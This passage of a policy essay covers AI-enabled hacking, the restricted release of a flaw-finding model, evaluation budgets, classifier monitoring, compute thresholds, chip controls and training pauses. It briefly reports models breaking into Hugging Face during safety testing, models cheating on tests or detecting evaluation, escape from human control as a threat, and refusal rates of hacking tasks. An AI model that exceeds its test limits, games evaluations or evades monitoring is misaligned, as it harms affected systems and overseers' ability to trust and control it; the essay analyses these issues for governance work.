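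The lower number of fixes that critics of the project often give is probably an undercount. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, which lists individual flaws, and Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) repeated the figure. But VulnCheck itself traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of known flaws to Anthropic, and Anthropic's dashboard shows 629 patches. Even 629 is small compared with the number of flaws reported.

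VulnCheck also reports that duplicate findings rose from 2 to 1,670 between September and November, and suggests that other people were finding and fixing the same flaws first. *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, so the rise isn't evidence that other people found the flaws first. A stronger criticism concerns the quality of the reports. In October, Anthropic began a scanning service for open-source projects that sign up. VulnCheck found that the curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports. The project had confirmed six as minor flaws and had not yet assessed the other nine.

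Attackers have exploited only 2 of the 442 flaws. VulnCheck argues that this shows Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But we would also expect few attacks if defenders fixed the flaws most useful to attackers in time. The figure also leaves out any flaws that attackers found themselves and kept secret.

### Whether restricted access bought useful time

Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) argue in *Beyond Glasswing* that restricted access gives defenders a valuable head start, much as lockdowns gave people more time during the Covid-19 pandemic. Defenders can look for flaws and prepare patches before attackers have an equally good model. The experience of companies that maintain their own software supports this view. Mozilla, for example, had fixed its 271 flaws within two months of the launch, at least three months before GLM-5.3 was available.

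Uren takes the opposite view in an article from late June. Uren argues that open-weight models were already good enough for ordinary hacking and would keep improving, so governments should spend less effort on guardrails and export bans and more on securing computer systems. Uren was right that the models would keep improving, and they caught up within months. But Uren also accepts that they could not yet run a fully automated campaign, so restricting Mythos Preview still kept some capability from attackers over the summer.

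The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, the restriction kept little from attackers. Mozilla's results suggest that Mythos was better, although they compare two different versions of Firefox. Schneier also complains that Anthropic released too little detail for others to check its claims. The public ledger was little help at first because, according to Garrity (2026) in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Anthropic published it in May and then did not update it for more than three months.

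Weaker public models could also find more flaws than many organisations had fixed. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in their own code. A better tool for finding flaws adds little for an organisation that already has a long list of known flaws to fix. Restricting Mythos Preview could still have helped such an organisation by keeping attackers from using the model during the repairs.

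Another criticism is that the restriction kept out the defenders who most needed help. Ee and Kraprayoon note that Glasswing's first partners were mostly large American companies, while hospitals, water companies and ports often have old systems and few security staff. These organisations benefit when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, but only if they install the patch, which they have to test first in case it disrupts their work. Ee and Kraprayoon doubt that access to a model would be enough for such organisations. They want governments to decide who needs help first, pay for suitable tools and send engineers to install them.

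Restrictions also made ordinary security work harder. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 blocked all 50 hacking tasks for users without special access, 46 for users approved for defensive work, and none for users approved to carry out test attacks. Checking users this way makes sense while attackers have no comparable model. Since November, both attackers and unapproved defenders have been able to download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which refused none of AISI's tasks, so the same checks now prevent much less harm.

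A longer delay would have helped volunteer-run software little without more people to fix the flaws. At about 90 patches a month, maintainers would have fixed only 2% of the remaining flaws during another month of restricted access.

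## What evaluators and monitors can do before a capability is cheap

Maintainers would have more time to fix their software if evaluators could tell them sooner what attackers will be able to do. One way to find out is to test a model with far more computation than ordinary users would pay for. If spending $1,000 on a task gets a result that $10 doesn't, and prices keep falling, that result will eventually cost $10.

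### How far ahead an expensive test can look

If evaluators spend k times the usual budget to get a result, and the price of that result falls by a factor of f each year, it will fit within the usual budget after ln(k) / ln(f) years. This is the formula for the expensive period, with the usual budget as the threshold. A result that takes 100 times the usual budget will fit within it after two years if prices fall tenfold a year, or after 15 months if they fall 40-fold.

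| Test budget | Prices fall 5.3-fold a year | Prices fall 10-fold a year | Prices fall 40-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the usual | 17 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| 100 times the usual | 33 months | 24 months | 15 months |
| 1,000 times the usual | 50 months | 36 months | 22 months |

Each extra row costs ten times as much but adds the same number of months of warning. When prices fall quickly, evaluators get less warning for the same spending.

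In AISI's cybersecurity tests, for example, giving the best models 20 times more tokens per task raised the length of task they could do from about 2 hours to about 14. If costs fall 13-fold a year, Roodman's average rate, the longer tasks should come within the smaller budget in about 14 months. AISI had also found that the length of task models could do with the smaller budget doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, going from 2 hours to 14 takes 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months. The two estimates are close, but both assume that past trends continue.

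Such forecasts can be badly wrong about timing. When OpenAI's o3-preview scored 88% on ARC-AGI-1 at about $4,500 per puzzle, someone who expected prices to fall tenfold a year would have predicted that the price would reach $12 in about two years and seven months. GPT-5.2 Pro reached that price in one year. The expensive test correctly showed that the capability was coming, but anyone who relied on the predicted date would have been unprepared.

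### How results change with the token budget

The preview works only if the expensive test finds something that the cheap one misses. In cybersecurity, it often does. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, reports that success rates rise by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubles. A model might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, a gain of about 5 points per doubling. Some results appear only with a large budget. No model completed AISI's 32-step cyber range with less than 30 million tokens.

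In software engineering, the gain from a higher token limit depends on the starting limit. AISI reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on two software benchmarks by about 25%. McFadyen and colleagues found almost no gain on the same benchmarks because they started from much higher limits.

To tell whether a model has stopped improving, McFadyen and colleagues measure how steeply its score is still rising at the largest budget:

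growth = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log10(2)

A model that scores 40% with 5 million tokens and 43% with 10 million gains about 10 points per tenfold increase in budget. McFadyen and colleagues call a rate below 1 point weak. By this measure, all ten models they compared on AISI's short cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even these large tests did not reach the models' limits. On HealthBench, the medical benchmark, all six models had levelled off by 16,000 tokens, so a preview that costs 100 times more is a waste of money there.

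A score can level off for different reasons, though. On the 32-step range, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score levelled off because the model was apparently stuck, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. How evaluators use the tokens also matters. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same HealthBench budget into ten separate attempts, the chance of getting at least one good answer rose from 50% to 78%.

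Evaluators with poor tools can miss a capability however much they spend. A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it run programs, keep notes and break a job into steps. D'Cruz, Pearson and colleagues (2025) found in *Frontier AI Trends Report* that in late 2024 the best scaffolds raised success on a software benchmark by almost 40% compared with the best model in a basic scaffold. A new model in a basic scaffold usually did no better than the previous generation in a good one. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold for all their main tests and describe their results as a lower bound.

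In another way, their method makes models look better than they would in ordinary use. They counted an attempt as a success if any of its answers was correct, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. When they counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. Counting any correct answer is reasonable for hacking, where the attacker can see which answer worked, but it is misleading for medical advice.

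New models can also exceed the forecast. AISI finds that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. MIRI finds no consistent trend in the gain per token, but agrees that the largest useful budget keeps growing. Either way, evaluators can infer little from one model's results about the most its successor can do. AISI also finds that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, so some capabilities found in an expensive test may not become cheap with the next release.

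### What a thorough test costs

A single long attempt costs little. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average and never more than $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550.

Testing for a capability costs much more when the model rarely succeeds. If a model succeeds at a task 5% of the time, all of an evaluator's first ten attempts will fail about 60% of the time (0.95^10). To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, the evaluator needs 59 attempts, which cost $3,540 for a single task at $60 each.

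Evaluators can save money by testing everything at the usual budget first and spending more only on the tasks the model fails. For example, five attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost $50,000 at $100 per attempt. If the model solves 70 of the tasks at $1 per attempt, they would instead spend $500 on the first round and $15,000 on the remaining 30.

Time and access limit testing as well as money. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some outside testers now get days with a new model before its release, when they used to get weeks. They often share a single connection that limits how many tokens they can use. AISI's 355 attempts could use up to 17.75 billion tokens. At a million tokens a minute, that would take more than 12 days, even if one tester had the connection to themselves.

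Building new tests is often more expensive than running them. To know how hard a task is for people, evaluators have to pay people to do it. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million. Hacking tests can also require unpublished software flaws. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a benchmark built on serious flaws of this kind. Each flaw would cost $50,000 to $100,000, and EquiStamp would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments.

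Cheaper inference helps evaluators less than it helps ordinary users. Gundlach and colleagues found that the total cost of running benchmarks stayed flat or rose, even as the price of reaching a given score fell. Evaluators mostly test the newest models on the hardest tasks, where prices are rising. They benefit fully from falling prices only when they repeat an old test.

A powerful model with a large budget can also do damage during the test. Axios reports that OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during safety testing in July 2026. Anyone who runs expensive tests to preview a model's hacking ability therefore has to pay for secure computers to run them on.

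### Capabilities that are harder to measure

METR's November statement, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

Evaluators are running out of tasks that models can't do. METR estimated in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of 12-hour tasks, but the 95% confidence interval for that length ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted that this length would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this result had made the forecast look much too low by March. With an interval this wide, though, even specialists can't easily tell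 whether progress has sped up.

AISI has the same problem, so it usually caps its tests at 2.5 million tokens. Without the cap, AISI says, models succeed so often on its short cyber tasks that it can't calculate how long a task they can handle. The low cap is useful for comparing models over time, but it hides what a well-funded attacker could do, so evaluators also need tests with larger budgets.

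Work that requires judgement is harder still, because no program can score it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results could mean such abilities are far off, or that models need better tools to show them. A larger token budget may not settle the question. A model can't easily use extra attempts if it can't tell which one is best, and people have to read everything it produces.

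Some models also cheat on tests or recognise that they are being tested, as former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios. A larger budget does not fix this, and a longer test may give the model more chances to do either.

### Publishing prices with scores

A benchmark score is much more useful for predicting when a capability will be cheap if readers know what the score cost to achieve. Gundlach and colleagues want evaluators to publish the price of running each benchmark and consider it when judging progress. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a new model is better or its developer paid for more computation.

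McFadyen and colleagues propose reporting scores across a range of budgets, to show what people with little money can do as well as what a government or a large company can do. Irregular suggests adding the cost per success, an average version of the cost-of-pass. The following figures are invented.

| Token limit | Average cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $1 | 1% | $100 |
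| 10 million | $6 | 20% | $30 |
| 50 million | $20 | 25% | $80 |

The model almost never has time to finish under a low limit, and under a very high one, most of the extra money goes to attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on their difficult tasks. Someone who wants many successes would choose the middle limit, where each success costs $30. An evaluator who wants to know the most the model can do needs the highest limit, even though each success costs more.

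Prices go out of date within months, so evaluators should publish token counts alongside costs. Anyone can then recalculate the cost when a provider changes its prices. The same report should include the model's tools, the number of attempts it had and any feedback it received, because each can change the result.

Evaluators may eventually be able to use runs at small token budgets to estimate how a model would perform at large ones. If a model gains 5 points each time its budget doubles, an evaluator could run it at 2, 4 and 8 million tokens and extend the trend to 64 million. AISI is developing such methods. They will be least reliable for the capabilities that matter most, which are those that first appear at a large budget. Below 30 million tokens, every model's completion rate on the 32-step range was zero, so there was no trend to extend. Counting the steps a model completes may give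 an earlier sign.

### Why small models need retesting

After evaluators find a dangerous ability in a large, expensive model, they have to keep testing smaller models for it to learn when it becomes cheap. General scores are a poor substitute for these tests because small models catch up unevenly, as GPT-5.6 Luna did with GPT-5.5.

A small model that fails a test at release may pass it later with the same weights, because someone may build a better scaffold for it or computation may become cheap enough to let it run for longer. MIRI estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computation used for a larger one needs about 25 times as much inference to match it. If a task costs $4 on the large model, the small one might manage it for $100. An evaluator who stops at $4 would record a failure and could wrongly conclude that the small model is safe.

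This substitution works better for some tasks than others. MIRI finds that small models benefit more from extra tokens on easier tasks, while large models benefit more on long, hard ones. Evaluators should therefore expect the ability to do short tasks, such as finding a simple flaw in a program, to reach small models before the ability to run a whole attack.

Retesting is cheap compared with the first test because the tasks already exist, and evaluators can start with the ones that only large models could solve. At the prices AISI gave in July, 100 full-length attempts on its cyber range would cost $119 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $8,500 with Claude Opus 4.5. It would be sensible to repeat the test whenever a developer releases a much better small model or scaffold, and whenever prices have fallen tenfold, which takes about 11 months at Roodman's rate of 13-fold a year. Retesting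 matters most for open-weight models, because their developers can't withdraw them if a later test finds something dangerous.

### What monitoring costs as tasks become cheap

A monitor can check a few expensive tasks carefully. When the same tasks cost a thousandth as much, there may be a thousand times as many of them, and the monitor has to spend far less on each. If an automated check costs a dollars per task, the monitor sends a share r of tasks to a human reviewer, and each review costs h, then

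monitoring cost as a share of task cost = (a + r × h) / p

where p is the price of the task. In the table below, the price falls tenfold a year and customers run ten times as many tasks, so they spend $1 million a month throughout. The automated check always costs 2% of the task. One task in a thousand goes to a reviewer, who costs $20 each time.

| Year | Price per task | Tasks per month | Automated checks | Human reviews | Monitoring as a share of spending |
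|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | 10,000 | $20,000 | $200 | 2.02% |
| 1 | $10 | 100,000 | $20,000 | $2,000 | 2.2% |
| 2 | $1 | 1 million | $20,000 | $20,000 | 4% |
| 3 | $0.10 | 10 million | $20,000 | $200,000 | 22% |

The automated checks stay affordable because they get cheaper along with the tasks, but human review does not get cheaper, and by year 3 it costs ten times as much as all the automated checks. To keep human review at $200 a month, the provider would have to send only one task in a million to a person. This is safe only if the automated check becomes much better at picking out the tasks that need human review.

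The cost of an automated check depends mainly on the size of the model that does it. A task in which Claude Fable 5.2 reads 200,000 tokens and writes 50,000 costs $3.60. Having a second copy read all 250,000 tokens once would add $2.00, or 56%. A smaller model at a twentieth of the price per token would add 10 cents, or about 3%. As small models improve, monitors can use them for checks that used to need a large one.

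Anthropic's constitutional classifiers show how far the cost of screening can fall. These classifiers are models that label text as harmful or harmless. Anthropic trained them on examples generated from a written set of rules and used them to screen users' requests and the main model's answers, mainly for help with weapons of mass destruction. The first version, described in early 2025, added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the main model. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that its successor added about 1%. For a service that spends $1 million a month on computation for the main model, the monthly cost of screening would fall from $237,000 to about $10,000.

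Most of the saving comes from checking in two stages. A very cheap first check screens every conversation and sends only suspicious ones to a more expensive classifier. If the first check adds 0.2% to the running cost, the second adds 20%, and 4% of conversations need the second, the total added cost is 0.2% + 4% × 20%, or 1%. The first check is cheap because it reuses calculations the main model has already done to write its answer.

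A check that reuses the main model's own calculations also works better for cheap models than a separate classifier does, because the computation it adds shrinks with the model's. A separate classifier that adds 23.7% to the computation needed to run a large model would add 237% for a model that needs a tenth as much.

False alarms also cost money, because they annoy customers or need a person to review them. The first version wrongly refused about 0.38% of ordinary requests, and the second about 0.05%. On 10 million ordinary requests, that is a drop from about 38,000 wrongful refusals to about 5,000.

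These are one company's figures for a narrow range of subjects. Fraud and hacking could be more expensive to monitor, since a single step often looks harmless and the monitor may have to read the whole task. Still, the cost of screening fell about 24-fold in roughly a year, faster than most estimates of how quickly the price of the tasks themselves falls. For closed models, cost is unlikely to be a good reason to go without automated monitoring.

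### Models on private hardware

None of this spending applies to a model that someone runs on their own computers. The provider's classifiers run on the provider's servers, and a person who downloads the weights doesn't have to run the classifiers. A cloud company that rents out chips knows who is paying and for how many hours, but it doesn't usually see the requests sent to the model.

Better monitoring by providers can't catch misuse on private hardware. If 20% of a capability's uses take place there, and the same is true of its harmful uses, a provider that catches 95% of the harmful requests it sees would catch at most 76% of all harmful uses. The actual share is probably lower, because people who expect a provider to stop them have the most reason to pay for their own hardware.

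At first, few people can afford to run a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro themselves, so most of its users send their requests to a company that could monitor them. Once a model with the same ability fits on a gaming computer, only those affected by misuse are left to notice it, such as a bank that watches for unusual payments or a company that watches its own network. They must pay for this monitoring, and their costs grow with the number of attacks.

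## Whether laws and release rules can act in time

Providers can't monitor people who run a dangerous model on their own hardware, but governments can act before that happens, for example by requiring tests before release or limiting who can buy powerful chips. Such rules help only if they take effect while few people have the capability.

The European Union's AI Act shows how long a law can take. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021 with no duties for general-purpose models. Negotiators agreed to add them in December 2023, developers had to comply from August 2025, and the Commission could fine them from August 2026. Governments and companies can act much faster without a new law. The US entries in the table come from an October 2026 article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

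| Rule or action | Dates | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, from proposal to enforcement for general-purpose models | April 2021 to August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| AI Act, from agreement on those duties to enforcement | December 2023 to August 2026 | 2 years 8 months |
| US government access to new models before release (voluntary) | Framework ordered in June 2026 | Up to 30 days |
| Withdrawal of two Anthropic models under US export controls | 12 June to 1 July 2026 | 19 days |
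| Wait before a new model may help to develop later ones | Proposed in November 2026 | 60 to 90 days |

The AI Act entries show how long it took to make and enforce a rule. The other entries show how long a measure holds a model back, or how long officials get to examine the model.

A legislature that starts work when a capability first appears will usually finish too late. In the 32 months between agreement on the AI Act's duties and their enforcement, the price of a $50,000 task would have fallen to about $590 if it fell 5.3-fold a year, or to about $54 at Roodman's average of 13-fold a year. Open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months on hacking, so they would have had time to catch up at least four times.

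The US government withdrew Anthropic's models quickly because it used export-control powers it already had. Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice. But when a government acts this quickly, companies and the public may not know what standard a model has to meet. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants governments to be able to block dangerous models, but through a defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

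### What a computation threshold misses

Most rules for advanced AI apply only to models whose training used more than a stated amount of computation. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26. Neither threshold accounted for inference, according to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026).

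A fixed computation threshold becomes less useful as training gets more efficient. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a given level falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, five times the AI Act's threshold. If the computation required falls by a factor of f each year, a model trained below the threshold can reach the same capability after ln(5) / ln(f) years.

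| Annual fall in training computation | Time until the threshold misses the capability |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 18 months |
| 16-fold | 7 months |
| 60-fold | 5 months |

A developer may not have to wait even that long, because more inference can make up for less training. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggests a rule of thumb that amounts to

effective training = actual training × (increase in inference)^0.7

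By this rule, using ten times more inference makes up for using a fifth as much training compute. A developer just below the threshold could therefore match the first model immediately by spending $100 on a task instead of $10. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations that performs like one trained with 10^27 when it uses 10,000 times more inference.

The rule implies that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 27 times as much inference to compensate, close to MIRI's estimate of 25. But extra inference helps much more with some tasks than others, so the loophole is larger for hacking than for giving medical advice.

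Ord considers counting inference towards the threshold. The serious difficulty he sees is that a training threshold identifies a dangerous model, while one that included inference would depend on how each customer used the model. The same model could be below the threshold for a customer who spends $1 on a question and above it for one who spends $10,000. Ord also suggests a lower training threshold, perhaps 10^24, for models that have learned to make good use of long reasoning. This would be easier to apply, but officials would have to decide which models qualify.

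Companies can also use large amounts of inference privately, for example to produce training data for their next model. Ord says the AI Act requires oversight only once a company deploys a model, so a company could make rapid progress without outsiders knowing. Ansari cites a later legal analysis that concludes the Act does cover models used inside a company, with narrow exceptions. Ansari thinks it is still unclear what a company would have to do about inference in such cases.

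### The case for keeping the threshold

Supporters of computation thresholds argue that they help regulators decide which models to examine. A developer can estimate a model's training computation before building the model, but can test its abilities only afterwards. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that few companies can train a frontier model, and that each does so only once or twice a year, so the rules place no burden on most of the industry.

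*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes compute thresholds as an initial filter. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) supports using them to select models for closer examination, but not to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead, because compute is a poor measure of risk. If regulators follow this advice, the developer of a harmless model that crosses the threshold has to do some paperwork and testing. Missing a dangerous model is a more serious error, because it might not be tested at all.

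Regulators can correct some of these errors without a new law. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that the AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold and add benchmarks without full approval from Parliament. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that it could designate ESM3, a protein model trained with 10^24 operations. This power is particularly useful in biology, where a small specialised model can be dangerous.

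If training efficiency improves threefold a year, however, the Commission would have to cut the threshold to a third of its previous value every year to keep covering the same capability. After four years it would be about 1.2 × 10^23, and many more developers could afford to cross it. The rules would then lose their main advantage, which is that they affect only a few companies.

A fixed threshold also covers more companies over time, because developers keep using more computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that training computation for frontier systems doubles every six months. The threshold therefore covers more and more ordinary new models while missing efficient copies of older, dangerous ones. It also relies on figures that developers report themselves, and no regulator has an independent technical way to check them.

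Computation thresholds are still worth keeping to identify the developers most likely to produce a new danger, but they are much less useful for controlling that danger once other developers can reproduce it. Helen Toner makes the same distinction between "frontier targets" and "fixed-capability targets". A regulator can track how close companies are to a new kind of AI by watching the largest training runs, but keeping novices from using AI to attack a power grid requires watching a growing number of smaller runs.

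### Whether small budgets catch up

If developers with little money eventually match the leaders, rules that cover only the leaders will work for a limited time. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that this will happen. They compare a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with one whose spending starts at $1,000 and grows about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. Performance is measured by loss, a model's average error when predicting text, which depends on the training computation C:

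loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

The loss can't fall below 1.7. Each tenfold increase in computation removes about 30% of the loss above that level, so each increase lowers the loss by less than the one before. The big spender pulls ahead at first but eventually has little left to gain, while the small spender keeps improving.

With these figures, the gap peaks after a little over three years and then closes slowly, so that after ten years it is still about 44% of its peak. The argument so far gives little reason to expect developers with small training budgets to catch up within a few years.

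People who only want to run a model catch up sooner than those who want to train one. If inference becomes ten times cheaper, a user can run a model ten times larger for the same money, but training that model properly takes about 100 times as much computation. Gundlach and colleagues describe the period when large companies have a big lead as a "governance window", in which regulators can concentrate on a few developers and trusted organisations can learn to handle powerful models. They also warn that a small group could use the same lead to gain power over everyone else.

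*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, shows that the conclusion depends on how one measures ability. Suppose the leader's model makes a mistake on 0.1% of steps and a cheaper model on 1%. On a ten-step task, the leader's model succeeds 99% of the time and the cheaper one 90%. If both error rates fall tenfold, the success rates rise to 99.9% and 99%, so the gap shrinks from about nine percentage points to about one.

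The gap looks different if we measure the longest task each model can complete half the time. At first, that is about 690 steps for the leader's model and about 70 for the cheaper one. After the improvement, it is about 6,900 and 690. The leader's model can still complete tasks about ten times as long, and the difference in steps has grown tenfold.

Many dangerous capabilities are more like the ten-step task. Once a model can reliably guide a novice through making a known poison, further improvement adds little to that danger. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that developers with small budgets may eventually reach many such capabilities. But attackers who want to hit as many targets as possible, or defeat defenders who are also improving, would still benefit from a larger budget.

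### What control of chips can do

While a capability needs a lot of inference, the number of chips people have limits how widely they can use it. After training, a developer normally has enough chips to run a huge number of copies of the new model ("millions", according to an estimate by Amodei that Ord cites). If the new capability takes 100 times as much inference per task, the same chips can do only a hundredth as many tasks. Someone who steals or downloads the model faces the same limit, so Ord expects both stolen weights and open-weight models to be less dangerous in that case.

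More efficient algorithms gradually weaken a limit on chips, just as they shorten the period when a capability is expensive to run. Suppose a group could have run 10,000 copies of an agent, but export controls cut its chips by 90%, leaving enough for 1,000. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the group will be able to run 10,000 copies on those remaining chips after about two years and one month. A control that only halved its chips would delay it by less than eight months.

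The control will still limit the group to a tenth of the copies it could otherwise run. That disadvantage matters in a contest between countries, because the rival's chips have become more productive too. It matters much less if the group needs only 10,000 copies to do serious harm, and hardly at all if it needs one. Fogelson and colleagues therefore describe limits on computing power as a delay rather than a permanent ceiling for capabilities that everyone can eventually reach.

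Controls work better on training a model than on running it. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Officials can look for a data centre with 10,000 chips, but they can't realistically inspect every building that could hold a few. Toner thinks export controls are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight chips in a basement, but more realistic for limiting who can train frontier models.

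Barnett wants governments to encourage small customers to rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying chips, and to require new chips to report their location. Cloud companies could then check who their customers are, as banks do. These checks are harder for inference than for training, because a provider may receive huge numbers of small requests from automated programs. Checking individual requests also intrudes more on users' privacy.

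Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that major providers already use the necessary technology for 15 of them. None was adequate against a capable government that wanted to evade the rules. These ratings apply to commercial providers, so they are of little use for judging controls on people who run models at home.

### Delaying one developer

Companies can also slow down voluntarily. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a general pause but proposes legislation to slow AI development. Under the proposed wait of 60 to 90 days, a company couldn't immediately use a much stronger new model to develop its successors. The company could still sell the model, so the wait alone would do nothing to prevent customers from misusing it.

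Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of this wait. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei calls this delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

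The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, expects the training delay to have much less effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the group's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research, which includes much of the work towards those capabilities, continues during the delay.

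The same model suggests that waits after training would have a larger effect if companies repeated them with every new model.

| Wait after each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very wide ranges. The estimate for the longer wait also assumes that companies start in January 2027 and apply the wait to every small improvement, which Lifland considers generous. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They explain that researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker.

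Delaying a new model doesn't lengthen the expensive period. If Anthropic would have been the first to reach a capability, a delay can postpone its first appearance only until a rival reaches it. Meanwhile, other developers keep making inference cheaper. If prices fall 13-fold a year, they drop by about a quarter in six weeks, so a capability delayed that long would be cheaper when it appeared. If it still became affordable to everyone on the same date as it would have without the delay, the expensive period would be six weeks shorter.

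The expensive period will last longer only if prices fall more slowly across the whole industry. At 13-fold a year, a thousandfold fall takes about 2.7 years. At tenfold a year it takes three, which gives society almost four more months to prepare. A single company can't cause that slowdown by postponing one training run. Anthropic's delay could still be worthwhile if it prevents the theft of a model or leads to a safer one, but the forecast of 2 to 3 days doesn't measure either benefit.

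### Restrict, prepare or adapt

People who want to restrict access to dangerous AI disagree about how far to go. Lifland wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown with China. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, also considers the 14-day wait far too short. Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and would risk letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Barnett wants governments to start tracking chips now so that they could restrict training later, but doesn't call for an immediate halt. Nobody knows when it will be too late to start, and some changes that would make control impossible are very hard to reverse.

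The case for restriction is strongest where the danger comes from the most advanced models, such as one that escapes human control, or where defence is very difficult. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz want governments to be ready to limit access to computing power for dangers that strongly favour attackers. For other dangers, they mainly recommend overseeing large developers and building defences.

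Governments can also pass rules in advance that take effect when a test gives a certain result. For instance, a law could require water companies to strengthen their security as soon as a government evaluator finds that any model can break into a typical water company, however much the model costs to run. If open-weight models gain the same ability four months after that test and the companies need three months to comply, they would finish with a month to spare. A legislature that started work on the law only after the test would almost certainly be too late.

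A rule triggered by test results depends on the quality of the test. Barnett warns that benchmarks often miss important abilities and that it is hard to turn their results into clear limits. Training computation is easier to measure, but an efficient model may never reach the threshold. A sensible law could use both triggers, requiring a test for models trained with high computation and imposing the stronger duties on any model with a dangerous result. Officials would still need the power to act when both triggers failed.

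Toner proposes putting most of the effort into resilience instead, since any given level of capability will spread anyway. This argument is convincing for ordinary hacking, but Toner doesn't apply it to AI systems that escape human control, because society has no experience of adapting to that danger.

Some of the work on resilience also needs legislation. Toner suggests, for example, checking orders for synthetic DNA so that someone with instructions for making a dangerous virus can't simply buy the parts. A supplier could check orders voluntarily, but until the law covers every supplier, buyers could go to one that doesn't.
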